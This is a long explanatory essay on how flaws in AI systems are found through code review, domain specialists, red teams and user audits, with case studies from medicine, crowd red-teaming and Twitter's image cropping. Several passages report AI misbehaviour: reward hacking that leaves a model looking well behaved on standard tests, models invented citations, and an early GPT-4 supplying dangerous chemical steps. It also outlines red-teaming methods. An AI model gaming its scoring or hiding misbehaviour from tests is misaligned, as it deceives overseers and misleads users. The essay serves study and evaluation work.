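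BenchJack could read the scoring code, while the three models saw only the instructions for each task. This probably explains part of the gap between 16% and nearly 100%, but the benchmarks also differed, so nobody can say how much. In both audits the researchers told the AI to look for ways to cheat, so neither figure measures how often models cheat in normal tests.

### Flaws that are not in the code

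Reviewers can miss flaws that appear only under particular conditions of use. They missed the Claude Code bug, which only an idle session triggered. A very careful reader might have predicted that bug, but some flaws appear without any change to the code.

In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) measured how often language models invent references, using another model to look up each reference on the web. The second model became worse at finding sources during the study, so it counted some real works as invented. Naboulsi noticed the problem during data collection, but a reviewer who approved the code beforehand could not have seen it. The study also estimated how much more often models invent references when a user asks for citations than when the user just asks for a longer answer. This estimate was 12.6 percentage points in the planned analysis and 28.4 after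 corrections.

A model's own habits are even harder to review because they depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, which nobody can read like a program. No line of OpenAI's code instructed its models to mention goblins. A reviewer might have questioned the reward for a "Nerdy" personality, but could hardly have predicted from it that the models would mention goblins.

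Naboulsi's main experiment shows how much a model's behavior can depend on its weights. It compared base models, trained only to continue text, with versions of the same models trained further to be useful assistants. Asking for citations sharply increased the rate of invented ones in the further-trained versions but not, on the whole, in the base models. A reviewer who read only the software that runs these models could not predict this difference.

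Tests of the finished model can miss such habits too. Naboulsi describes an experiment in which Qi and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained a model on 80 sets of tasks whose scoring it could cheat. The model then misbehaved in situations very different from those tasks, yet on many standard tests it appeared as well behaved as before. A careful reviewer could have found the loopholes in the scoring code before training began, but closing them after training would not remove what the model had learned.

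## What domain specialists find that others miss

Nobody can read a model's habits from its weights, so someone has to judge its output. For medical or legal advice, the obvious judges are doctors and lawyers. These domain specialists know what a right answer looks like, but may not know how to test a system. A cardiologist can recognise bad advice about a heart attack, but a tester with no medical training may be better at getting a chatbot to give it. Few experiments separate the two skills, and the clearest one is more than thirty years old.

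### A telephone bank with 16 problems

Nielsen (1992), in *Finding Usability Problems Through Heuristic Evaluation*, gave three groups of people the same printed dialogue and asked them to find its flaws. In it, a customer uses a telephone keypad to move $1,000 from a savings account to a checking account. She chooses transfers from a spoken menu, enters the accounts, types the amount in cents and confirms. She hears only at the end that she does not "have access to use this function". The real reason the transfer fails is that she never authorised the bank to accept transfers by phone.

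The 31 novices were computer science students who had finished one programming course and had no formal knowledge of interface design. The 19 usability specialists had graduate degrees or several years' work in the field, but no special experience with telephone systems. Another 14 people, whom Nielsen called double specialists, knew both fields. On average, a novice found 22% of the 16 known problems, a usability specialist 41% and a double specialist 60%. Each kind of expertise added 19 percentage points. The table shows the share of each group that found the three most serious problems and the five on which telephone experience helped most.

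| Problem | Novices | Usability specialists | Double specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error message comes much too late | 68% | 84% | 100% |
| Customer must enter dollars as cents | 68% | 74% | 79% |
| Error message is imprecise | 55% | 63% | 64% |
| Menu gives each number before its option | 3% | 11% | 71% |
| Customer must press # even where it is unnecessary | 3% | 32% | 71% |
| Voice repeats ten digits instead of naming the account | 6% | 26% | 64% |
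| Menu skips from 1 to 3 | 42% | 42% | 79% |
| Voice reads account numbers in pairs of digits | 6% | 47% | 79% |
| Average for all 16 problems | 22% | 41% | 60% |

The five telephone problems account for about two-thirds of the gap between the two groups of specialists. On those five, the usability specialists averaged 32% and the double specialists 73%. On the other eleven, the averages were 45% and 54%. Nielsen concluded that the double specialists had experience with this kind of interface and were not necessarily better at usability in general. For example, a caller who hears "three for transfers" has to remember the number before she knows whether she wants it. Putting the number first is harmless on a screen, so someone who had only worked on screens had little reason to object.

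Nielsen chose the five problems because they had the largest gaps, which exaggerates the pattern somewhat. But all five clearly relate to listening rather than reading.

More than half the novices found each of the three worst problems, and Nielsen thought that fixing these alone would improve the system tremendously. Anyone who imagines being the customer can see that the refusal comes too late. But only 3% to 16% of the novices found each of the other five problems that Nielsen rated as major.

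Even the double specialists were poor at noticing what was missing. Only 21% pointed out that the error message didn't explain how to solve the problem. Across several studies, Nielsen found that missing features were harder to notice than other problems in printed designs, but not in working systems. He thought the likely reason was that someone using a working system gets stuck when a feature is missing, while someone reading a printout can turn the page. His own first list of problems left out six of the 16, which he added after reading the other evaluators' reports.

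This result comes from one short dialogue whose flaws were in an interface, not in advice. It probably applies well to the menus and messages around an AI model, but it may understate how much knowing the field helps people find flaws in the model's answers.

### Wrong answers that read well

People usually ask a chatbot a medical question because they don't know the answer, so a fluent wrong answer looks to them much like a right one. This kind of error is harder for a user to notice than a bank transfer that won't go through.

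In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) had scientists question a language model about their own papers. One question concerned "BVI noise", where BVI stands for blade vortex interaction. The model expanded the letters as "Boundary Value Problem" and gave an explanation that was consistent but wrong. Another scientist asked how diffractive optics are made. The model described their properties and uses instead, and the scientist remarked that most of the answer was true but "none of it is how they're made". A reader new to the field would struggle to notice the first error and might well miss the second.

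Omissions are even harder to notice. One of the scientists worried that people who hadn't read a paper closely would never know the model had ignored an important section of it.

Studies suggest that lay people have trouble recognising flawed medical advice from AI systems. In *But it sounded confident* (2026), users judged accurate and inaccurate medical advice from a chatbot. Their judgements of the accurate advice were mostly consistent, but they showed strong scepticism towards the inaccurate advice in some scenarios and notable agreement with it in others. *Generative AI and health misinformation*, a review from October 2026, reports that lay people often accept incomplete or misleading explanations as evidence-based.

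Neither result shows how much better doctors would do with the same answers. Specialists can also miss many errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in the output of an AI system that rates videos of teaching, then asked experts to check it. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct judgements. The study had no lay group, so it doesn't show how much their expertise helped.

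The value of an expert's objection also depends on how often the system is wrong. If 25 of 100 judgements were wrong, experts with these rates would catch 11 of them and object to seven or eight correct ones, so most of their objections would be right. If only five were wrong, they would catch about two and object to nine or ten correct ones. A developer should therefore expect a growing share of specialists' reports to be false alarms as a system improves, unless the specialists have time to check their doubts against a source.

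Recent studies mostly test either experts or lay people, not both on the same outputs. Martin-Boyle and colleagues came closer by comparing scientists with a model developer. Two scientists wrote feedback on 68 of the model's answers. They and the developer then labelled the errors, using 49 labels in all. Both sides used 20 of these labels, the developer alone used another 14, and the scientists alone used the other 15. The developer paid more attention to whether the model could extract information and handle different formats, while the scientists paid more attention to scholarly quality and whether an answer might mislead someone.

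This is weaker evidence than it looks that each side sees flaws the other misses. Some of the difference is in wording. For example, the scientists had labels such as "accurate" and "complete", while the developer wrote "no issues". The developer was also labelling feedback that the scientists had already written, so the study can't show what the developer would have noticed alone.

Field knowledge did help in one case, where the model described the testing of a set of microphones but left out the main test. The developer labelled the answer as lacking crucial information. The scientist, who knew the order of the tests, also labelled it a chronological error, which is a more useful description for anyone trying to repair the system.

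### Doctors and engineers at the same table

*Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (Chang, Farah and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which 80 clinicians, students, engineers and other technical professionals looked for failures in ChatGPT. They sat at tables that each had at least one clinician and one computer scientist or engineer. They wrote realistic healthcare prompts, such as requests to summarise a patient's notes or suggest a treatment. The organisers told them not to include artificial provocations, such as telling the model that it was a racist doctor.

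The teams judged the answers first. Six medical students then reviewed them all, with two students for each answer and a third to settle disagreements. They looked for danger to patients, breaches of privacy, factual errors and bias. The event produced 376 distinct prompts, which the researchers ran on three versions of ChatGPT and later on a fourth, GPT-4o. Of the 1,504 answers, 20.1% were inappropriate, and about half of those contained factual errors.

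| Version | Share of answers that were inappropriate |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 25.8% |
| GPT-4 | 16.5% |
| GPT-4 with internet access | 17.8% |
| GPT-4o | 20.4% |

These percentages aren't estimates of how often ChatGPT gave bad medical answers in ordinary use, because the participants were trying to make it fail. Newer versions were not always safer. On 81 of the prompts, GPT-3.5 answered appropriately but at least one later version did not. A team could therefore check an update for new flaws by reusing specialists' old prompts, which is much cheaper than assembling the specialists again.

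Chang and colleagues observed that participants with medical backgrounds contributed clinical scenarios, including ethically difficult ones, while technical participants contributed ways of pushing the models to their limits. This is plausible, but the experiment can't measure either contribution. Every team included a clinician, so there was no team without one for comparison. Even if there had been, the medical students' review would still have added medical knowledge at the end.

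Some of the published examples can be recognized as failures without specialist knowledge. GPT-3.5 estimated a due date of 30 November for a pregnant patient whose last period had started on 1 September. Anyone who knows that pregnancy lasts about nine months can see the mistake. Most people would also object to GPT-4 agreeing to draft a letter telling a man that he had brain cancer, which the user planned to leave in the lobby of the man's office.

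Finding other failures took skill at testing. When a user asked GPT-4 to fill in the blanks in a Chinese patient's notes, it made her a computer programmer. That detail alone could be chance. The testers also compared the answers to prompts that differed only in the patient's race, sex or name, a method that requires no medical training. But some of the results took clinical expertise to interpret. The models included pain management in the plan for White patients who had fallen but left it out for Black patients.

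A user asked GPT-4 with internet access about a woman with chest pain whose heart tracing lacked a particular sign. The model ruled out the type of heart attack that the sign indicates. A medical reviewer noted that the sign can take up to 12 hours to appear, so a later tracing might show it. A lay reader would almost certainly have accepted the answer, and acting on it could be dangerous.

The medical reviewers' work was slow even when they knew the subject, because ChatGPT sometimes cited real articles, with the correct authors, journal and year, that didn't support its claims. Medical knowledge helped the reviewers judge whether an article was relevant, but they still had to open and read each one to check that it supported the claim.

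An experiment could isolate the clinicians' contribution by randomly assigning clinicians and engineers to either mixed teams or teams from their own profession. Every team would need the same amount of time, and one medical panel would have to grade all the answers without knowing which team produced them.

### A model that predicted the doctors

Specialists sometimes find that a system does well at the wrong task. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital software, sold a model that warned of sepsis, a severe response to infection that can be fatal. In 2021 Andrew Wong and others at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 hospital stays. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports an area under the curve of 0.63, which means that the model would assign a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis than to one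 who did not 63% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

The Epic Sepsis Model raised an alert for nearly one in five patients, and only 12% of those patients went on to have sepsis. It also missed two-thirds of the patients who had sepsis, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic disputed the study.

Much of the disagreement was about what to count as sepsis and when it began. Karandeep Singh, a doctor on the Michigan team, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified cases from hospital bills. Doctors know that billing practices differ between hospitals and departments, so bills don't reliably show who had sepsis. Epic had also dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics.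 The model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. But clinicians miss some cases, and an alert is of little use to a doctor who has already started treatment.

An engineer could have checked Epic's calculation without finding this flaw. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition. Epic had built the same assumption into both the model and its test, as OpenAI did when it used approval ratings both to train and to test GPT-4o. Seeing why Epic's assumption was bad required knowing how hospitals work.

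Besides medical knowledge, the Michigan team had the hospital's own records and people who could analyse them, and it didn't depend on Epic for its conclusion. A doctor with only the medical knowledge might have suspected the same flaw but couldn't have measured its effect.

The 0.63 figure also came from a single health system. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that results from outside tests of the first model ranged from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83, which is about as good as Epic said.

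Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022 that addressed earlier criticisms of its method. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The new version scored between 0.82 and 0.92, while the old one scored between 0.65 and 0.84 there. This time, Epic's own figures, 0.83 to 0.86, were in line with the outsiders' results.

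False alarms remained common with the new model. At a setting that caught 60% of sepsis cases, between 74% and 87% of the visits it flagged did not involve sepsis. According to Epic, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original model in August 2025, even though its flaw had been found.

### How expertise can narrow a search

Developers can also bring in specialists before release. From August 2022, OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts in fields including chemistry, cybersecurity, nuclear risk, law and healthcare to probe early versions of GPT-4. In one test, an expert asked in everyday language for help making a dangerous chemical at home, and an early version supplied the steps. It takes a chemist to judge whether such steps would work, though anyone could have typed a similar request. OpenAI used the experts' findings to collect more training data, and the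 version it released refused the request.

This shows that specialists can help a developer repair dangerous behaviour. How much they add is unclear, because OpenAI did not report how many of the flaws its own staff had missed.

A company also has to choose which fields to recruit experts from before it knows where the flaws are. OpenAI acknowledged that its choice of fields probably favoured risks that were already prominent among academics and AI companies. Most of the experts had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and many had advanced degrees or industry experience, so they were less likely to notice flaws that mainly affect people from other backgrounds. OpenAI counted lived experience as expertise, but mostly selected people for their research or professional work.

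Specialists can overlook a whole type of flaw even within their own field. In the second part of their study, Martin-Boyle and colleagues recruited ten more scientists with 10 to 45 years of research experience. Each wrote 12 questions about three of their own papers and thought aloud while reading the model's answers. All ten noticed places where the model had misinterpreted a paper. Only one noticed invented details in a citation, because the model had got that scientist's own name wrong.

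The researchers then gave the scientists a checklist, and eight reported that citation details were invented. The scientists were reading about their own papers, so they already knew enough to spot the errors. They seem to have concentrated on the science and not thought to check the references. A developer who knows that language models invent references can warn them in a sentence.

The scientists always used the checklist after the free reading, so some of the improvement may have come from looking twice. But a second look alone would probably have turned up more errors of other kinds too. With the checklist, only two scientists reported further mistakes in basic details. None reported further misinterpretations, perhaps because all ten had already found some.

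The free reading was also useful because it revealed three kinds of invented content that the original team had not listed: equations, technical properties and outside knowledge. Organisers should therefore probably let specialists search freely before giving them a list. The study used a fairly small, open model that ran on local computers. Stronger models make subtler mistakes, so specialists may need more help finding them.

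### When linguists guided the crowd

Some evidence suggests that bringing in experts has only limited benefits. *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?* (Parrish, Huang and colleagues, 2021) tested whether linguists could improve the examples that paid online workers write to train and test language models. Each worker read a sentence and wrote one statement that was definitely correct given the sentence, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. Given "Jenny loves all animals", for example, "Jenny hates dogs" is definitely incorrect.

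Workers often develop habits that a model can exploit. If they tend to use the word "never" in incorrect statements, a model can learn to label any statement with "never" as incorrect, without using the original sentence. It will then score well despite learning little about what the sentences mean.

Parrish and colleagues divided 99 workers into three groups, which wrote examples over five weekly rounds. The first group worked without expert guidance. For the second, five linguists reviewed the examples after each round, banned words that gave the answer away and offered small bonuses for meeting challenges, such as avoiding all the main words in the original sentence. The third group got the same guidance and could also talk to the linguists in a chatroom.

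The linguists found and reduced weaknesses in the data. A model trained on an existing dataset scored 87% on the unguided group's examples, but 82% and 84% on those of the two guided groups. Models were also worse at predicting the label from the statement alone on the guided groups' examples. But models trained on those examples were no more accurate than models trained on the unguided group's, either on questions that other people had written to fool a model or on text from different sources.

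If a linguist's time costs $40 an hour, guidance raised the cost per example by 31% without the chatroom and 59% with it. The chatroom nearly doubled the linguists' hours but had no measurable benefit.

These results are a good reason to doubt that fixing the flaws experts notice will make a model better in general. They provide less evidence about whether experts are good at finding flaws, because nobody counted what each group would have found in the same data. The models were also small by today's standards, and each was trained on only about 15,000 new examples.

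A similar randomised trial produced results more favourable to experts. In *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol* (Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues, 2021), online workers wrote multiple-choice questions about short passages. Some got no feedback, some got it from experts and others got it mostly from the best-performing workers. On the questions whose answers every checker agreed on, people beat a language model by 7.0 percentage points when the writers had no feedback, 9.7 when they had workers' feedback and 13.9 when they had experts' feedback.

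Expert feedback also cost less, at $4.23 per question including the experts' time, compared with $5 for worker feedback. It was better mainly at producing questions that were both hard and clear. In the full sets, which included questions that people disagreed about, the two kinds of feedback led to questions that were almost equally hard for the model.

The experts in this trial were researchers who study how well models understand language. They knew what makes a good test, but needed no special knowledge of the passages, which came from sources such as travel writing and fiction. Their success is therefore better evidence that skill at testing helps than that knowledge of a field does. In both trials, expert guidance made tests harder for models. Harder tests are useful to someone looking for flaws, even if training on the same examples doesn't produce a better model.

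## What red teams add, and how their membership changes the result

A red team's job is mostly to make hard tests. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for its own troops and red ones for the enemy.

A red-teamer first chooses a harm, such as a recruitment chatbot favouring younger applicants. She writes a request that might trigger it, reads the reply and uses it to write the next request. If the chatbot treats a 30-year-old and a 60-year-old alike, she might leave out their ages and give only the year each finished school. When she gets a bad answer, she records the whole conversation so that the builder can reproduce it.

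People can type almost anything into a chatbot, so a red-teamer never finishes testing it, whereas a code reviewer has a fixed amount to read. The red-teamer has to decide where to look, and that depends on what she knows, what the organisers tell her and what she regards as harmful. If she finds nothing, she may have looked in the wrong places.

### Hackers and testers

Votipka and colleagues (2018), in *Hackers vs. Testers*, interviewed 25 people who look for security flaws in software. Some were testers, who usually check a product before release. The others were hackers who search with permission, often after release and for a bounty. The two groups described similar processes but got different results. Votipka and colleagues attributed this mainly to the hackers' experience with a wider variety of flaws, which taught them more about what to look for.

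If that is right, a company that wants to turn its testers into hackers would do better to let them practise on many kinds of flaws in many kinds of programs, because giving them the hackers' procedure won't be enough. But the interviews record what people said about their own work, and nobody counted what the two groups found in the same program.

In Basili and Selby's experiment, by contrast, years of experience made little difference to how many faults people found. Neither study tested why, but both results could be true if variety of experience matters more than its length, since ten years on one product may teach a tester less than two years on twenty.

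### Anthropic's crowd in 2022

In an early large exercise, Anthropic paid 324 people in the United States, nearly all from the online marketplace Mechanical Turk, to attack its language models. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports 38,961 attacks. The instructions asked workers to "make the AI behave badly" and suggested a few topics, but did not define harm. After each message, workers saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, and at the end of each conversation they rated their own success from 0 to 4.

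The number of attacks overstates how widely the crowd searched. About 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks. Anthropic paid $7.50 to $9.50 for every five conversations, which rewarded speed, and some workers repeatedly reused one sentence with a word or two changed.

Reviewers sorted a sample of 1,000 attacks by topic. The most common topics were discrimination, hate speech, violence, unethical behaviour (such as lying and cheating), and bullying. Among these, attacks aimed at unethical behaviour succeeded relatively often, perhaps because such behaviour is subtler than an insult.

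The models' training data included computer code, but Ganguli and colleagues saw no attacks that tested whether the models would write harmful programs. A small number of Anthropic staff also tried the models informally and found successful types of attack that were missing from the crowd's nearly 39,000 attempts.

We can't tell from the study whether the crowd lacked expertise, because Ganguli and colleagues did not know their workers' professions. They asked workers to look for offensive and harmful things that the model might *say*, so even a programmer had little reason to ask for code. They acknowledge that they could have mentioned code in the instructions, which they had kept open to encourage creativity. The staff also knew how Anthropic had trained the models and were not paid by the conversation.

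A lack of expertise more clearly affected the judging. Some workers asked for dangerous technical instructions, and Ganguli and colleagues weren't sure that those workers could tell whether the answers would work. Even on ordinary topics, people often disagreed about which attacks had succeeded. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, agreement among four raters was 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the five ratings to success or failure.

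Later work suggests that instructions can matter considerably. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of which relied on people. The instructions ranged from one line to several hundred words, and the time allowed ranged from half an hour to two weeks. Some organisers named a single danger, while others asked for any bad behaviour.

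Feffer and colleagues took five real sets of instructions, including Anthropic's from 2022, and rewrote them to name different harms in more or less detail. They gave the rewritten instructions to an AI attacker, which made 22,500 attacks on five models. The attacker succeeded more often when the instructions included examples of harm and less often when they defined the harm explicitly. Naming the harm very broadly or very precisely worked better than naming it at a level in between.

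People may respond to instructions differently from a language model. But if two red teams work from different instructions, nobody can tell how much of the difference in their results comes from their members.

### Who attacks and who judges

In the best experiment on membership, *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), 225 people held 8,360 conversations with one company's language model, all following the same kind of instructions. Software assembled each conversation's instructions from up to five parts: a rule to get the model to break, how hard to push, a pretended reason for using the chatbot, a topic the person chose and, for hate speech and stereotypes, a group to target, defined by race, gender or both.

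Members of the targeted group made half of the attacks aimed at that group, and outsiders made the other half. Weidinger and colleagues expected group members to know the insults and stereotypes used against them better than outsiders do, so that their attacks would be more like those of a real malicious user.

Two people who had not taken part in a conversation then judged whether the model had broken the rule, on a four-point scale from "definitely" to "definitely not", and explained why. If their ratings differed by at least two points, a third person read their reasons and gave another rating. The judges normally belonged to the targeted group, but the researchers also collected ratings from people outside it for comparison.

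| Measure | Members of the targeted group | Outsiders | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that broke the assigned rule | 26% | 29% | 0.30 |
| Attacks that broke any rule | 41% | 35% | 0.10 |
| Conversations judged to break the hate speech rule | 50% | 41% | below 0.01 |
| Conversations judged to break the stereotypes rule | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if membership made no difference. Only the gap in judging hate speech would be unlikely to arise by chance alone.

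The results for attackers don't rule out an effect of membership. A real gap of a few points could easily have gone unnoticed, and the table counts successes rather than kinds of flaw. Members and outsiders could succeed equally often by drawing out different stereotypes, in which case a mixed team would find more than either group alone. The detailed instructions specified both the rule and the group, which may also have helped outsiders do as well as members.

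Group membership affected both how many conversations judges objected to and which ones. Members objected more often when the model referred to their group indirectly or repeated a "positive" stereotype. Outsiders seemed more likely to object when the user made a hateful remark and the model didn't challenge it. They were also more likely to cite a disclaimer or refusal from the model as a reason not to object.

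Whether the members' extra objections count as real flaws or false alarms depends on who has the authority to decide. Weidinger and colleagues give that authority to the people the speech targets, because of their experience. That is reasonable for offence, but they made this choice before the experiment rather than deriving it from the results. A company checking whether an answer broke the law might treat some of the same objections as false alarms.

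All the participants lived in the United States and tested one model in English. When the paper combines the two rules, it gives figures for outsiders' ratings of 30% in the text but 38% and 39% in its tables, so the separate figures above are safer to use.

Assigning targets to the attackers exposed a flaw they might have missed if they had chosen their own. The model produced hate speech or stereotypes more often about some combinations of race and gender, including some groups of non-white women, although it was not significantly more likely to do so about any one race or gender. A team that tested race and gender separately could have overlooked this, whoever its members were.

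### Where red teams don't look

Weidinger and colleagues also compared their conversations with samples from Anthropic's crowd and from a public contest at the 2023 DEF CON hacker conference, and with conversations in which ordinary users had flagged a bad response. They used software to sort all the conversations into 20 clusters by content.

Two of these clusters, one mostly about advice and recommendations and the other about images and software, contained 44% of the conversations that users had flagged but less than 1% of the conversations from the three red-teaming exercises.

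Part of this gap is harmless. Users flag answers that are merely useless, and some users could do things the red teams could not, such as upload a file. The models were also different. Still, the red teams in all three exercises had different members, yet they mostly ignored the subjects that produced many of the users' complaints. A more varied team would probably not have fixed this if the organisers had still asked it to look for hate speech, crime and private data.

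### Red teams at work

For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of prompts for red-teaming. All had a background in computer science. None had worked with experts from other fields on red-teaming, although one had worked with biologists on drug discovery.

Some testers could see what they were missing. One said that only a professional could judge whether an answer about making poison gas was accurate. Another, who worked abroad, wasn't sure whether to count questions about smoking cannabis as harmful, because the law was different at home. A third said he had asked a model in English and Chinese whether long phone use would affect his eyesight. The English answer was that he would ruin his sight and the Chinese answer was that he needn't worry, a difference only a tester who used both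 languages would have noticed.

The choice of harms also depended on personal judgement. One participant included mostly requests for illegal advice because he thought fake news about celebrities was less serious. Nineteen of the 22 looked only at single exchanges, so they would miss flaws that appear later in a conversation.

Ten participants reused existing collections of attacks, and often adopted the original creators' ideas of what counts as harm. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues list the attacks by Anthropic's 2022 crowd workers as one of four widely used collections. Whatever one group of workers missed can therefore stay missing from other people's tests for years.

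The figure of none in 22 does not describe AI companies' own red teams. OpenAI, for example, had outside specialists test GPT-4. Fifteen of the participants were PhD students, and only three people from industry agreed to take part, so the interviews are better evidence about the researchers who publish the prompts that others reuse.

Majumdar and colleagues recommend mixed teams in which engineers look for weaknesses in the model, policy experts for conflicts with regulation, ethicists for problems with values, and domain specialists for real-world effects. This sounds sensible, but they offer no data comparing such teams with purely technical ones.

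Even a well-chosen team may not be free to search for flaws. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 15 people in China who tested AI systems for technology companies, government projects or universities. Eleven said that red-teaming started only after developers had built the software, and four said that it sometimes started just before release. Fixing a serious flaw that late is expensive and causes delays.

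One tester recalled that on the fifth day his boss hinted that the team should let the defenders win, to avoid trouble later. Another team found it could interrupt the sensors that supplied data to an AI weather system. The company's leaders were furious and ordered the team to stop, even though the defenders had no way to fix the weakness.

Junior staff can't easily resist such pressure. In one government project, six junior red-teamers faced 17 senior engineers, and in another the whole red team was four part-time interns. A red team's membership therefore affects both whether it finds a flaw and what happens to the finding afterwards.

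Working closely with the developers can also narrow the search. One interviewee said that red-teamers who knew how their colleagues had trained the model tended to look for flaws along the same lines. But Anthropic's staff found attacks that outsiders had missed. Inside knowledge probably helps testers find flaws related to the design but distracts them from others, so there is a reason to include some members who have it and some who don't.

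Domain specialists didn't always know how people would use a system. Psychologists advised one company on a therapy chatbot that gave users standard psychological questionnaires. The questionnaires were sound, but users were often confused or dissatisfied when an AI sent them. The company had to shorten them because users were impatient with the chatbot in a way that clinic patients were not.

Some red teams had little say in what they looked for. An outside expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of four or five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would use them. A team working from such a list can test every term and still learn almost nothing about whether the system gives bad advice or discriminates.

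Ren and colleagues heard only one side of these disputes, from a small number of people in one country. Their interviews show ways that red-teaming can go wrong, but not how often it does.

### Is red-teaming for show?

In 2024 Feffer and colleagues argued that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every AI risk comes close to "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without making them much safer. In all six public cases they examined, the red team found problematic behaviour, but no builder decided against releasing the model. Builders published examples of the findings in only three cases. They often said little about their fixes, so outsiders couldn't judge whether the fixes had worked.

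There is also no agreed minimum for what counts as red teaming, so a company can invite a few people to try a chatbot for an afternoon and truthfully announce that it has red-teamed the product. Feffer and colleagues add that an internal team might never recommend blocking a release because it has a conflict of interest, while an external team might recommend it but usually has no power to enforce it.

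The best reply is that in all of the same six cases, red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. An exercise purely for show would be unlikely to do that. OpenAI also used its experts' findings to fix problems in GPT-4 before release, so releasing a model doesn't prove that its builder ignored the findings. Feffer and colleagues themselves think red-teaming is useful, and they accept that companies may do more in private than they publish. They object mainly to vague exercises that stand in for a full assessment.

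This reply defends the method convincingly, but it doesn't show that any particular company acts on what its red team finds. Majumdar and colleagues consider red teaming a performance unless the organisation tracks the problems, ranks them, reduces the serious ones and checks that the repairs haven't caused new ones. The weather system would fail that test, although its red team was evidently good at finding flaws.

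Feffer and colleagues suggest questions for organisers, including how much risk is acceptable, what would count as success and who is responsible for repairs. Answering these before the search begins makes it harder for a manager to decide partway through that the defenders should win.

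## Users, crowds and bounty hunters

Red teams can overlook the subjects that users complain about most. Users run into flaws while trying to get something done, so they don't have to guess which subjects matter. There are also far more users than red teamers. Suppose a flaw shows up in one of every 100,000 conversations. A red team that holds 2,000 conversations has about a 2% chance of seeing it, but a million users who each hold one conversation a day will encounter it about ten times a day.

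Many of those users won't notice the flaw or won't bother to report it. If one in 50 reports it, the company gets a report about every five days. Users also use the system in more languages and for more purposes than a small team can cover.

### Everyday auditing

In 2021 Shen and colleagues introduced the term "everyday algorithm auditing" to describe how users notice, question and test harmful behaviour in systems they use. Li and colleagues describe its usual phases: someone notices a problem, others spread the word, people suggest explanations and test them, and the builder or an authority responds. Some audits skip phases or stop early.

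*Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, by DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues, used interviews, diaries and workshops to study how people look for flaws in algorithms. Participants' experience of prejudice strongly influenced where they looked and how they interpreted what they found, so a large crowd of similar people may miss the same flaws. Comparing notes with others helped participants a great deal.

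Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022), in *End-User Audits*, point out that experts can test only the ideas that occur to them. They built a web tool that lets people without technical training audit Perspective API, a widely used program that rates how toxic text is. According to Stanford's AI institute, HAI, lay people using the tool found the problems that experts had already found and some that nobody had flagged. The tool helped them form and check their ideas, so the result doesn't show that lay people would do as well without it.

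### Twitter's cropped photographs

In 2018 Twitter began using a model to crop photographs for its timeline. The model had learned from recordings of people's eye movements to predict where someone would look first, and the software cropped each picture around the point the model scored highest.

Twitter had tested the model for bias before launch. According to Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020), the company put two faces in one picture, recorded which one the model selected, and repeated this 200 times for each pair of groups, such as white and Black people. It found no racial or gender bias.

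On 18 September 2020 Colin Madland, a white PhD student, noticed that Twitter kept showing his face and cropping out a Black colleague's. Other users posted tall pictures with Barack Obama at one end and Senator Mitch McConnell at the other. The crop seemed to favour McConnell whichever end he was at.

Li and colleagues collected 11,323 tweets about the case from 10,160 people, 94% of whom tweeted only once. They trained software to sort the tweets, and it classed 69% as emotional reactions and about 10% as evidence. Far fewer people therefore tested the system than tweeted about it. But Li and colleagues think the other tweets also helped, by attracting attention from journalists and Twitter.

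A few striking pictures can't show that a model favours one group in general, so one user ran 92 trials with a standard set of photographs. In these trials the model favoured Black faces, the opposite of what the pictures had suggested.

Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, settled the question with a much larger test. These three Twitter researchers drew 10,000 random pairs of celebrity photographs for each comparison of two groups defined by race and gender. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) gives the gaps, which correspond to these percentages:

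| Comparison | How often the model chose the favoured group |
|---|---|
| Women and men | Women, 58% |
| White and Black people | White people, 54% |
| White and Black women | White women, 57% |
| White and Black men | White men, 52% |

Without bias, every figure would be close to 50%. Twitter's original test was too small to reliably detect gaps like these. With 200 trials, chance alone can easily move the result by up to seven percentage points in either direction. If the true figure was 54%, a test of that size had only about a one-in-five chance of showing a statistically significant gap. With 10,000 trials, the margin of error is about one point. But the two tests used different photographs, so the gap may not have been the same in both.

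Yee and colleagues suspected that the model responded to contrast. Most of the celebrity photographs had dark backgrounds, which make light skin stand out. The user who ran 92 trials had used a white background, which would explain the opposite result. The explanation was tentative, but it shows how a careful outsider can get a misleading answer from a test that differs from ordinary use in one detail.

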